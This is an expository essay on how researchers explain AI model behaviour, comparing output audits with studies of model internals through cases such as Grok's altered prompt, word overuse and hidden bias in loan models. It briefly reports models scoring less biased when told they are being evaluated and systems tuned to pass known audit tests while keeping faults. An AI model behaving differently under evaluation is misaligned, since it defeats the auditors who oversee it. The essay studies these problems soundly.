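xAI gave its explanation late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company also began to publish Grok's system prompts. Its account fits the outputs well, but xAI had an interest in the matter, and no collection of outputs could show whether the change was unauthorised. In February, xAI had already blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and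 Donald Trump.

Asking Grok for an explanation did not help, because its answers conflicted. Its reply to one user was that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported. Its reply to CNBC, according to eWeek, was that nobody had programmed it to discuss "white genocide". The first answer matches xAI's account, perhaps because the instruction was still in the text that the model was continuing. But models can also produce plausible reasons that have no such basis, so a reader had no way to tell which answer to believe.

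The "MechaHitler" posts two months later were harder to explain. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to KnowTechie, the historian Angus Johnston challenged the idea that users had manipulated Grok, pointing to hateful posts that nobody had provoked. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI blamed a code update that it called "independent of the underlying language model". The faulty instructions included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison noticed that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so a published prompt is not always the one in use.

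xAI's word "independent" is also misleading. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made two points in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025): chatbots first learn from unfiltered online data, and the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. An instruction to be blunt would be unlikely to produce antisemitic tropes from a model that had never encountered any. If Hall is right, the posts needed both the data and the instruction. Giving the same instruction to a model trained on carefully filtered text would test this.

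### Habits from post-training

A pattern that seems to come from a system prompt can also come from tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

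The system prompt was only part of the cause, but an outsider with these figures would have blamed it. OpenAI could also examine the rewards, which are scores used in training to make a model favour some responses over others. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other responses to the same task. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training examples helped spread the pattern.

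GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins anyway. OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention them in Codex, its coding tool. A researcher who studied the model only through Codex might see few mentions of goblins and wrongly conclude that the model had no such habit. In this case outsiders can check the instruction's effect, because OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it.

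Outsiders can rarely see the rewards a company uses in training, but they can compare versions of an open model. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, listed possible reasons why ChatGPT uses words like "delve" and "intricate" so often in scientific abstracts. The words were far rarer in older abstracts, news texts and Wikipedia, so pretraining data is an unlikely source, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what those data were. Another theory was that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers spoke varieties of English in which "delve" is more common, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no variety that used the words especially often, but most of their samples had only about a million words each, which is weak evidence about rare words.

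Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model continue the same 9,853 abstracts. At the time, Meta was the only major developer to have released both versions of a model. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The increase must come from Meta's post-training, but post-training has several parts.

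To test one of them, Juzek and Ward imitated the training stage in which people choose between responses. They recruited participants in Africa and Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants saw two versions of an abstract and chose the one with more of the words the tuned model overuses 52.4% of the time. The preference is slight but statistically significant, and training on many such choices could amplify it. But Juzek and Ward had picked the most contrasting pairs from hundreds of generated versions, and the abstracts in each pair may have differed in other ways that participants liked.

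### Separating pretraining from tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows when a pattern becomes visible, but tuning may only bring out a tendency that pretraining already created. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning by swapping the tuning data of two models. They studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

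OLMo and T5 differed on some of these biases, including the tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tuned T5 scored 0.50 and the tuned OLMo −0.32. If the tuning data caused this difference, OLMo should score more like T5 after training on T5's tuning data, but if pretraining caused it, OLMo should keep its own pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, to measure the effect of chance. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data, and the seeds made only a small difference. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design.

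In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from the training sets of three open model families by political leaning. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and about 6.3. The researchers also gave the models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions with 30 samples per version, to reduce the influence of wording and chance.

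Across eight policy issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, although base models gave weaker and less consistent answers. Ceron and colleagues call the link "associative rather than causal". The stances in the four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own.

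There is less evidence about how tuning data affects political leanings. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between OLMo's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases and those of two post-training datasets. But one dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

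### Matching outputs to training text

When the training data are public, a researcher can search them for the words of a particular output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data include 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. The program finds the longest passages in a response that also occur word for word in the training data.
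2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, which gives long and unusual passages the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring ones, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. For each remaining passage, it retrieves up to ten training documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It joins passages that overlap, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
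5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole exchange.

The search is fast because the index is sorted, like the words in a dictionary, and the program takes about 4.5 seconds per response. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the program found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, presents such matches as a way to identify and attribute memorised content. Its example is a short biography of Celine Dion in which several passages match the training data word for word. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for its claims.

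Their warning is right, because a match shows only that the words were in the training data. OLMo may have learned the line about an adventure from that piece of fan fiction, from other pages that contain it, or by combining common phrases. The fan fiction was a necessary cause only if deleting it from the training data would change the story. The match also doesn't explain why the model used the line in this story, which may depend on the prompt or on tuning.

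A missing match is just as hard to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke the match. Matching can miss the source of a social bias too. A story in which a surgeon overrules a nurse may share no long phrase with any training document and still follow a plot that the model learned from thousands of them.

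### From a match to a cause

A stronger test estimates what would happen if the training data were different. *TRAK* (2023) presents a method for estimating which training examples lead a model to produce a given output. One of its tests involves tuning a model on a set of abstracts, finding the facts it gets right only after tuning, and checking whether the method can identify the abstracts that express those facts. Liu and colleagues say that influence functions, which are older methods with the same aim, need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

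Researchers can also add text and observe the effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, which reports six linked studies, five of them about China. They first searched a public collection of Chinese web text for long passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere.

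Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data commercial models were trained on, so the researchers gave several of them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that these phrases were in their training data. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

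Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web text. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The comparison matters because Chinese writing without any state influence might also be more favourable to China than English writing is.

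This experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not that it explains a commercial model's answers. For the second claim, Waight and colleagues rely on the pattern across their six studies. GPT-3.5 described Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, commercial models questioned in a country's language were also more favourable to its government where that government had more control over the media. Waight and colleagues write that no single piece of evidence is decisive, and that influence through training data best explains the results of all six studies.

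### The stack argument

Offert and Dhaliwal think that critics often skip this kind of work. They describe a style of criticism in which someone interacts with a system, sees it break, and takes the failure as proof of a structural fault in the algorithm, or in algorithms generally. Their most prominent example is Safiya Umoja Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression*. In their view, such critics imagine a stack of components that every input passes through in order, and assume that exposing one bad component brings down the whole stack, like pulling a block from a Jenga tower.

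They object that today's systems don't return the same output each time, and that the product may have changed before the critic uses it again. They suggest thinking of pipelines instead, in which data, instructions and models feed into one another. The goblin habit fits this description, since OpenAI's models may have learned it partly from earlier models' outputs.

Fifty pictures of students, nearly all of them men, establish a strong default even in a probabilistic system, so Offert and Dhaliwal go too far when they say that the older criticism works only for deterministic systems. Their argument is stronger against claims about which component is at fault. A critic who attributed Grok's posts in May 2025 to its training data alone would have mistaken the effect of a temporary instruction for a permanent feature of the model.

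Structural claims can also rest on evidence other than outputs. Offert and Dhaliwal accept that the problems Noble describes are structural, and that studies of political economy, which examine ownership, money and power, support this conclusion. They question only how critics reach it. Critics can combine outputs with other evidence, as Udupa does when she studies public controversies alongside her own exchanges with models. The claim that someone at xAI could change overnight what Grok told millions of people about South Africa rests on the company's own statement, so it would stand even if no copy of the deleted posts had survived.

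Documents can also help distinguish influences that outputs alone don't separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models from different regions judged political figures differently. A developer's region affects the training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules, which the study says are hard to disentangle from outside. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points to regulations that require Chinese companies to restrict politically sensitive content. If a Chinese model won't discuss a protest, its training data may contain little about it, or the company may be complying with the law. The regulations make the second explanation more plausible, though they don't prove it for any particular refusal.

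A critic who claims that a model writes nurses as women because of web text, or because of tuning, needs the base model or an experiment with different training data. For most commercial systems, only the company can provide either. Knowing who owns the model or which laws apply to it can't show which explanation is right.

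## The argument that studying outputs misses internal causes

A loan model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike in a thousand matched pairs may not use race at all, or it may use race twice in ways that cancel out. The pairs don't show which. Many critics of output studies rely on some version of this point. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A study of outputs shows how a model responds to the inputs that researchers tried.
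2. Different internal processes can produce the same responses to those inputs.
3. Why the model responded as it did, and how it will respond to other inputs, depend on which process is at work.
4. So a study of outputs alone can't settle why a model responds as it does, or how it will respond elsewhere.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The dispute is about why a model produced its outputs and how it would respond to inputs that nobody tried. Many findings don't depend on the answers. If a model gave the same application a lower score under the name Lakisha than under Emily, that remains true whatever happened inside the model.

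### Two loan models that agree on every name

Take two invented models that score loan applications out of 100 and approve any score of 60 or more. Both work out a financial score, F, from the applicant's income and debts. Model A returns F unchanged. Model B returns

F − 15r + 15n

where r is 1 if anything in the application suggests that the applicant is Black, and n is 1 if the name suggests it. Otherwise they are 0. Nobody need have designed model B this way. Its developer might have noticed a penalty for Black names and trained the model until the gap disappeared, and the training might have added a correction without removing the penalty.

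An auditor takes an application with an F of 68 and a covering letter in standard English, and changes only the name. For Lakisha, model B subtracts 15 points and adds them back. Both models return 68 for every name on the auditor's list, and a longer list of names would make no difference. A letter in African American English does:

| Covering letter | Name | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
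| Standard English | Emily | 68 | 68 |
| Standard English | Lakisha | 68 | 68 |
| African American English | Emily | 68 | 53 |
| African American English | Lakisha | 68 | 68 |

Model B rejects Emily when she writes in African American English, because the letter triggers the penalty and her name doesn't trigger the correction. An auditor who compared the names using only letters in this dialect would find a 15-point gap in Lakisha's favour, and might conclude that the model is biased towards Black applicants.

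Changing the models can also make them give different results. Suppose the bank retrains model B on new data and the correction shrinks from 15 points to 6. Lakisha's score in the original audit would fall to 59, and the bank would refuse her. Model A has no correction, so its scores could not change in this way.

A third model might subtract 15r and then add 15r. It would give the same output as model A on every possible application, so no study of outputs could tell them apart. Applicants would get the same decisions from either model as long as nobody changed it. Someone could still object to a bank's software estimating race, even though the estimate wouldn't affect any decision.

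### Folk theories and black boxes

Offert and Dhaliwal think the phrase "black box" has misled critics of AI. The phrase came into the humanities from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. They write that if AI systems are black boxes, then it seems that probing their inputs and outputs must be enough to work out how they function. In their view, this assumption produces "folk theories", which seem to work in practice but have no connection to the technical reality.

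They cite Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home heating for the term. Some people treat a thermostat like a tap and set it far above the temperature they want, to warm the room faster. This doesn't help, because an ordinary thermostat only switches the heating off at the chosen temperature. But the room does get warm each time, so they keep believing their theory. Someone who audited model B with names alone would be in a similar position.

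Offert and Dhaliwal are just as critical of explainable AI, the branch of computer science that builds tools to account for a model's decisions, and they don't conclude that critics should study activations. They argue that researchers in that field have an interest in presenting models as black boxes, because this creates the need for their tools. Offert and Dhaliwal call some of these tools "spurious and quasi-scientific". They also think the black box description is false. Engineers build each new model on earlier designs and often reuse all or part of older models, so a scholar can learn a good deal from a system's history.

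They therefore want critics to be more open to technical fields and to read AI systems as closely as literary scholars read texts. They say critics are currently like Wutz, the schoolmaster in a Jean Paul story who is too poor to buy books and writes them himself from the titles in a catalogue. De Seta's explanation of the Shutterstock watermark is an example of what they want, since he found the source in a technical report without examining any activations. The developer's records could help in the same way with model B, because an auditor who read that the bank had trained away a gap between names would know to test other signs of race.

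### The auditors' case

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) addressed this argument to regulators. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than send prompts and read the outputs. Casper and colleagues warned that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the fault in place. They added that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system.

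Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor may want to know whether a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being a conservative or a liberal. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect examples and look for pandering, but one who also has the model's activations can train a classifier to infer the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, they argue, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

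This test will rarely clear a capable model. A chat assistant has to keep track of what users tell it, if only to answer questions like "Which party did I say I vote for?", so a classifier will usually find that information. But as Trott cautioned about BERT, a model may not use what a classifier can extract, so the auditor would still not have answered the original question.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Their position here is close to Offert and Dhaliwal's. Because companies worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites.

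### The case for intervening on components

The philosophical version of the argument starts from interventionism, James Woodward's theory of causation. On this theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Millière and Buckner apply the theory to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that researchers have to change a mechanism's parts one at a time to explain how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this for neural networks.

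Proponents of this argument say that reading information out of a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. They imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. Researchers also have to change the information in the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

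One common method is activation patching:

1. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. The output is "Paris".
2. They run it on "The capital of Germany is", and the output is "Berlin".
3. They run the German prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones from the French prompt.

If the output now shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to name the capital. The researchers then repeat the third step for other components.

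Patching the loan models would expose model B at once. A researcher would save the value of n from Emily's application, which is 0, and insert it while the model scored Lakisha's. Her score would drop from 68 to 53. Changing the name on this application can't isolate the effect of n, because any name that changes n also changes r. An auditor could separate the two by putting Emily's name on a letter in African American English, but would first have to think of testing dialect. Patching separates them without a second cue, which is a strong reason to want white-box access.

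### Prompts are interventions too

Defenders of output studies have replies to each step of the argument. Holtzman and Tan object to the idea that only people who study internals do experiments. They argue that changing a prompt is also an intervention, on the input instead of on a component.

Output audits can identify causes under Woodward's definition. If an auditor changes only a name and the decision changes, the name caused the difference. Millière and Buckner contrast the search for mechanisms with "merely observing input-output patterns", but a well-run audit also controls its inputs as carefully as a laboratory experiment does.

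The reply establishes less than Holtzman and Tan need. Intervening on the prompt identifies a cause in the prompt but doesn't show how that cause produces the output. The argument also applies to researchers who actively intervene, because it requires only that they try some inputs and not others, as even the most careful experimenter does.

### Same answers, different processes

The best evidence that different processes can give the same answers comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers have worked out in detail how some of these networks calculate. Holtzman and Tan cite a study that found more than one method, including two called the clock and the pizza.

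A single network can change its method during training. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a network first memorised the answers to its training sums. It then developed a general method, which turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations. The memorised answers faded only after that. The network got the training sums right both when it relied on memorised answers and when it calculated them.

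New sums can distinguish memorisation from a general method, because a network that has only memorised answers gets them wrong. But for a middle period, the network still did badly on new sums even though the general method was already forming. Anyone who counted correct answers would have seen no progress and then a sudden leap. The researchers could follow the gradual change because they were measuring the network's internals.

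Evidence from real language models is less direct. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) traced, layer by layer, how Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa arrive at their top guesses for the next word over 2,398 text openings. The paths were very different, but the models also differ in design and don't always make the same guess. The study is therefore better evidence that internal processes vary than that different processes can produce identical outputs. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies the argument to psychologists' use of models as stand-ins for people. A model can match human answers while using different representations and search strategies, so a close match can make it look like a better explanation of human thinking than it is.

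### What a wider range of inputs can rule out

Two processes that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on a larger set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that success at a task doesn't show how a model does it, but call the usual contrast between behaviour and mechanism misleading. Researchers can look for "signatures" of a particular process, such as the edge cases where it should fail. In the loan example, the outputs for the four combinations of name and dialect are such a signature. They rule out model A and any other model that ignores both cues, but they don't prove that model B contains a penalty and a partial correction.

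*Position* (2026), which defends behavioural tests, makes a related distinction between how well a system performs and which strategy it uses. Two systems can score identically on every measure and still follow different strategies, so researchers need tests designed to tell the strategies apart. Holtzman and Tan give the example of a model that could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same cipher. A system that had fully grasped the rule could do both, so the failure is evidence against the model having fully grasped it, and finding that failure did not require examining the model's internals.

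Some findings that seem to need internal access do not. Researchers often report that a model's activations contain the right answer when its output is wrong. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines, in five models, how much of this gap can be detected only with internal access. In one set-up, the correct response was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", but the model always answered "yes". Its scores still distinguished valid items from invalid ones. The score for "yes" exceeded the score for "no" by a wide margin on every item, and the margin was wider when the item was valid.

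Moving the cut-off between the two answers brought accuracy to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to about 82%, mostly by causing the same shift. A researcher who tried only one prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model, but trying a better prompt would have corrected it without examining activations.

An auditor who tests more inputs still has to work out which ones to try. The auditor has to think of dialect before testing it, and there is no complete list of the ways an application can suggest race. Examining model B's internals would have revealed a component that responds to the letter as well as the name, and the auditor could then have tested letters.

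Evidence about a model's internals can also fit more than one explanation, because researchers record activations on a limited set of texts and patch a limited set of components. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study of BERT in which researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron. Those sentences shared a convincing pattern, but with a different collection of sentences the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most to something else. The results from the first collection had fitted more than one account of what the neuron did. People with white-box access can run more kinds of experiment, which lets them rule out more explanations, but they still have to generalise from the cases they tried.

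Researchers who study a model's internals also have to choose what counts as a part. Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an animal, has no single correct breakdown into components. A biologist may study organs, cells or molecules, depending on the question. If so, "the process at work" in the argument is less definite than it sounds, and two researchers could describe one model's process differently without either being wrong.

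### Explanations that don't need the process

Holtzman and Tan's most ambitious reply is that many explanations don't depend on the internal process at all. They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that handles information. A shop till illustrates them:

| Level | Question | Shop till |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and why? | It adds prices, because the sum is what the customer owes |
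| Algorithmic | By what steps and representations? | Decimal digits, with carrying |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Gears or a chip |

Holtzman and Tan think that prompting works best at the computational level and the study of internals at the level of implementation, and that the two approaches meet between those levels. Someone can understand why a shop till's total came to £14.20 without knowing whether the till contains gears. Similarly, the finding that a model handles best the ciphers that are common on the internet helps explain why it has the skill without describing the steps it follows.

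That is a real explanation, and much work in the humanities aims at explanations like it, but the argument applies at this level too. "The model scores applicants on their finances" is a computational description, and it fits both loan models on every application in the auditor's first test. But for the letters in African American English, it is true of model A and false of model B. Such a description covers inputs that nobody has tried, so a finite set of outputs underdetermines it. Marr's scheme lets researchers explain behaviour without mentioning components, but those explanations may still be false of untested inputs.

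The defenders have a better reply to the other half of the premise, which concerns prediction, because a forecast doesn't always require knowledge of the process. Suppose a regulator draws 1,000 applications at random from those a bank receives and scores each one under both names. If the scores never differ, then at 95% confidence the names matter in fewer than about 0.3% of applications like these. The calculation is the same whatever goes on inside the model. The audit would also detect model B, provided some real applicants write in African American English. If one letter in twenty is in that dialect, the sample will contain about 50 such letters.

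In this sense, Cen and Alur can hold that an audit of outputs shows how a system behaves in practice. They add that whatever the audit finds is a property of the system itself, and that the audit needn't change when the developer adopts a new architecture. After such a change, researchers who trace circuits may have to start again.

The forecast holds only while the future resembles the sample. It no longer holds if the bank retrains the model or starts lending to a different population, and it is useless if the model behaves differently when tested. Holtzman and Tan write that language models "do not suffer from observer effects". This is true in that a model in a new conversation doesn't remember the previous experiment, but it is too strong as a general claim. In an experiment in *Value Leakage*, adding a sentence that announced an evaluation reduced the measured bias of almost every model.

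Knowing the process doesn't guarantee a forecast either. AI Frontiers describes a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Similarly, a researcher who understood how model B handled English letters would still be guessing about Spanish ones. Knowing the mechanism is most useful for suggesting where behaviour might change, but researchers still have to test outputs to confirm that it does.

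Some "why" questions are about what people knew or intended, and neither outputs nor activations can answer them. Cen and Alur point out that much of US law takes intent into account. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which pushed emotional content up the feed. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this in 2021 from a whistleblower. Tests of the feed might have shown that angry posts did well, but they couldn't have shown what the company knew.

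### Whether anyone can do better

A more practical reply is that studying a model's internals doesn't work well enough to replace studying its outputs. Holtzman and Tan say that taking apart a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of resources, if it is possible at all. They add that the only completely faithful explanation of an output is the entire calculation, which would be useless to a reader. AI Frontiers likewise notes that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in a paragraph.

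The commentary also mentions a March 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind researchers that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. These break a model's activations down into many separate features, ideally each with one recognisable meaning. The method had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

None of this affects the argument's logic. If internal methods fail, the questions they were meant to answer stay open, and outputs are no better as evidence than they were before. AI Frontiers also doesn't recommend going back to outputs alone. It favours studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits, which also requires white-box access.

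The complaint about scale also needs qualifying, because researchers can collect features from very large models. By 2024 they had extracted millions from versions of Claude and GPT-4. But according to Millière and Buckner, they lack an agreed way to tell whether a given feature plays any part in the model's computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise does not assume that current methods can deal with the failures that output tests miss.

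Holtzman and Tan are more persuasive about how discoveries happen. Researchers found through prompting that models solve more mathematics problems when told to think step by step, which no analysis of weights had predicted. Studies of internals have often followed such findings. For example, researchers first noticed that models copy sequences from earlier in a text, and later identified the components responsible, now called induction heads. Even if output studies can't settle a question, researchers might not have thought to ask it without them.

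### Humanists who look inside

A few humanities scholars have studied models' internals directly. Dobson (2023), in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*, describes several ways to do this. Dobson distinguishes explanation, an account of how a system reached a decision, from interpretation, an account of what the ambiguities in its operation might mean. Humanists are trained in interpretation. Dobson also notes that companies benefit when their systems are called black boxes, because the label lets them disclaim responsibility for what they built and keep investigators out.

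One of these methods uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. A language model gives a word a different embedding in each context, so a scholar could compare which words have the closest embeddings to "nurse" in sentences about hospitals and in sentences about wars. Another method examines attention heads, the components that determine how much each word affects the representation of the others. The basic version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. A scholar can map which words a head connects, or disable the head and see what the model can no longer do.

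Only the last of these is an intervention in Woodward's sense. If the embedding of "obedient" lay close to that of "nurse", the model would contain the association but might not use it when writing a story. Charts of embeddings can also mislead. Embeddings in the basic version of BERT have 768 dimensions, and reducing them to two distorts the distances that a reader is meant to interpret. Dobson admits that opening these systems involves "more than a little speculation and guesswork".

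Boisnard (2026), in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, compared how three models represent 301 artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. The models place images and texts in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to words that describe it. Boisnard scored how political each artwork was in a model by its position along a line from the model's vector for "apolitical neutral" to its vector for "political engaged". Google's SigLIP placed 59.4% of the works on the political side, while OpenCLIP placed 4% there. African masks had the highest political scores in SigLIP, but OpenAI's CLIP classed them as apolitical.

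The percentages are limited evidence because they depend on where the line's midpoint falls. If one model placed every artwork slightly further towards "political", its percentage could rise sharply while the order of the works stayed the same. The model that always answered "yes" raised the same problem. The order is better evidence, and it differed between the models. On an axis from dark to bright, OpenAI's model put Joseph Kosuth's neon works among the brightest, although the photographs of them have black backgrounds and few bright pixels. SigLIP put paintings by Rembrandt and La Tour among the darkest.

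Boisnard thinks that OpenAI's model responded to the idea of neon, which it had learned from captions, and not to the light in the picture. Photographs of switched-off neon signs would test this. If they also scored as bright, that would support the guess. The comparison can't show that training data caused the difference between the models, because SigLIP was also trained by a different method. Boisnard accurately describes the approach as observing behaviours instead of deducing mechanisms. In models of this type, the vectors are the end product of the computation, so the study examines an unusual kind of output more than it examines a process.

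Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, propose combining linguistic anthropology with the study of models' internals to learn how models represent the links between language and culture. Their case study is the journalist Kevin Roose's 2023 conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. In theories of politeness, the preferred response to a question is an answer, and a speaker who refuses should soften the refusal. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused with an apology and a reason. Roose repeatedly ignored the chatbot's questions without any softening, so he was the less polite of the two by this standard.

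Jones and colleagues infer from such skill that the model has fairly robust representations of the social side of language, although they work only from the transcript and deliberately avoid referring to inner states. This inference is open to the underdetermination argument. Something in the model must differ between a question it answers and one it declines, but the transcript is equally consistent with a general representation of politeness and with thousands of separate habits picked up from polite text. A researcher could choose between these explanations by looking for a single component that affects apologies, softened refusals and forms of address.

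Twice in the conversation, a list of destructive acts that the chatbot had just written disappeared from the screen. Roose called this a safety override. Jones and colleagues suggest that it might be better to see it as a "repair", conversation analysts' term for speakers correcting a problem in their talk. But if a separate filter deleted the lists, the model didn't correct anything, and may have had no information that they were gone. The transcript would look the same either way. The answer depends on how Microsoft built the product, so activations wouldn't be the first place to look for it.

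## What has been found inside models that pass output audits

The invented loan model B passed an audit of names because a penalty and a correction cancelled out. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England looked for something similar in a real model. They had it decide on mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name and found no gap in its decisions. They then examined how the names affected its activations.

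### Equal approvals on 1,500 applications

The main tests used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google. Each application gave a name, a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, a county and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In each of 1,500 matched pairs, one copy of the application had one of 15 White-associated names and the other had one of 15 Black-associated names. The prompt asked for "A" to approve or "B" to deny, and the researchers' software blocked every other token. The letter with the higher score was the decision, and the gap between the two scores measured how strongly the model favored it.

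Gemma approved 409 of the 1,500 applications with White names (27.27%) and 407 of the 1,500 with Black names (27.13%). The decision differed in only 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the White name and 10 the Black name. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time (McNemar's test, p = 0.83). A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from half a percentage point in favour of Black names to three quarters of a point in favour of White names. Gemma's decisions were about equally firm for both groups.

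Gemma approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so it was distinguishing between them. In a side test, the base version approved everyone, apparently because "A" is a more common token than "B". An audit would have found equal treatment there too. Because the base version made no real decisions, comparing it with the post-trained version can't establish whether post-training produced the latter's equal treatment.

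### Difference vectors

Gemma processes a prompt in 48 layers. After each layer, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, or vector, which the next layer then modifies. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded this vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Write h_{i,B} for the vector at a given layer when application i carries a Black name, and h_{i,W} for the vector when it carries a White name. The mean difference vector over N pairs is

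μ = (1/N) Σ_i (h_{i,B} − h_{i,W})

An invented model with only two activations shows how this works:

| | Black name | White name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | (10.2, 5.0) | (10.0, 5.1) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| Application 2 | (8.0, 6.1) | (8.0, 6.0) | (0.0, 0.1) |
| Mean difference, μ | | | (0.1, 0.0) |

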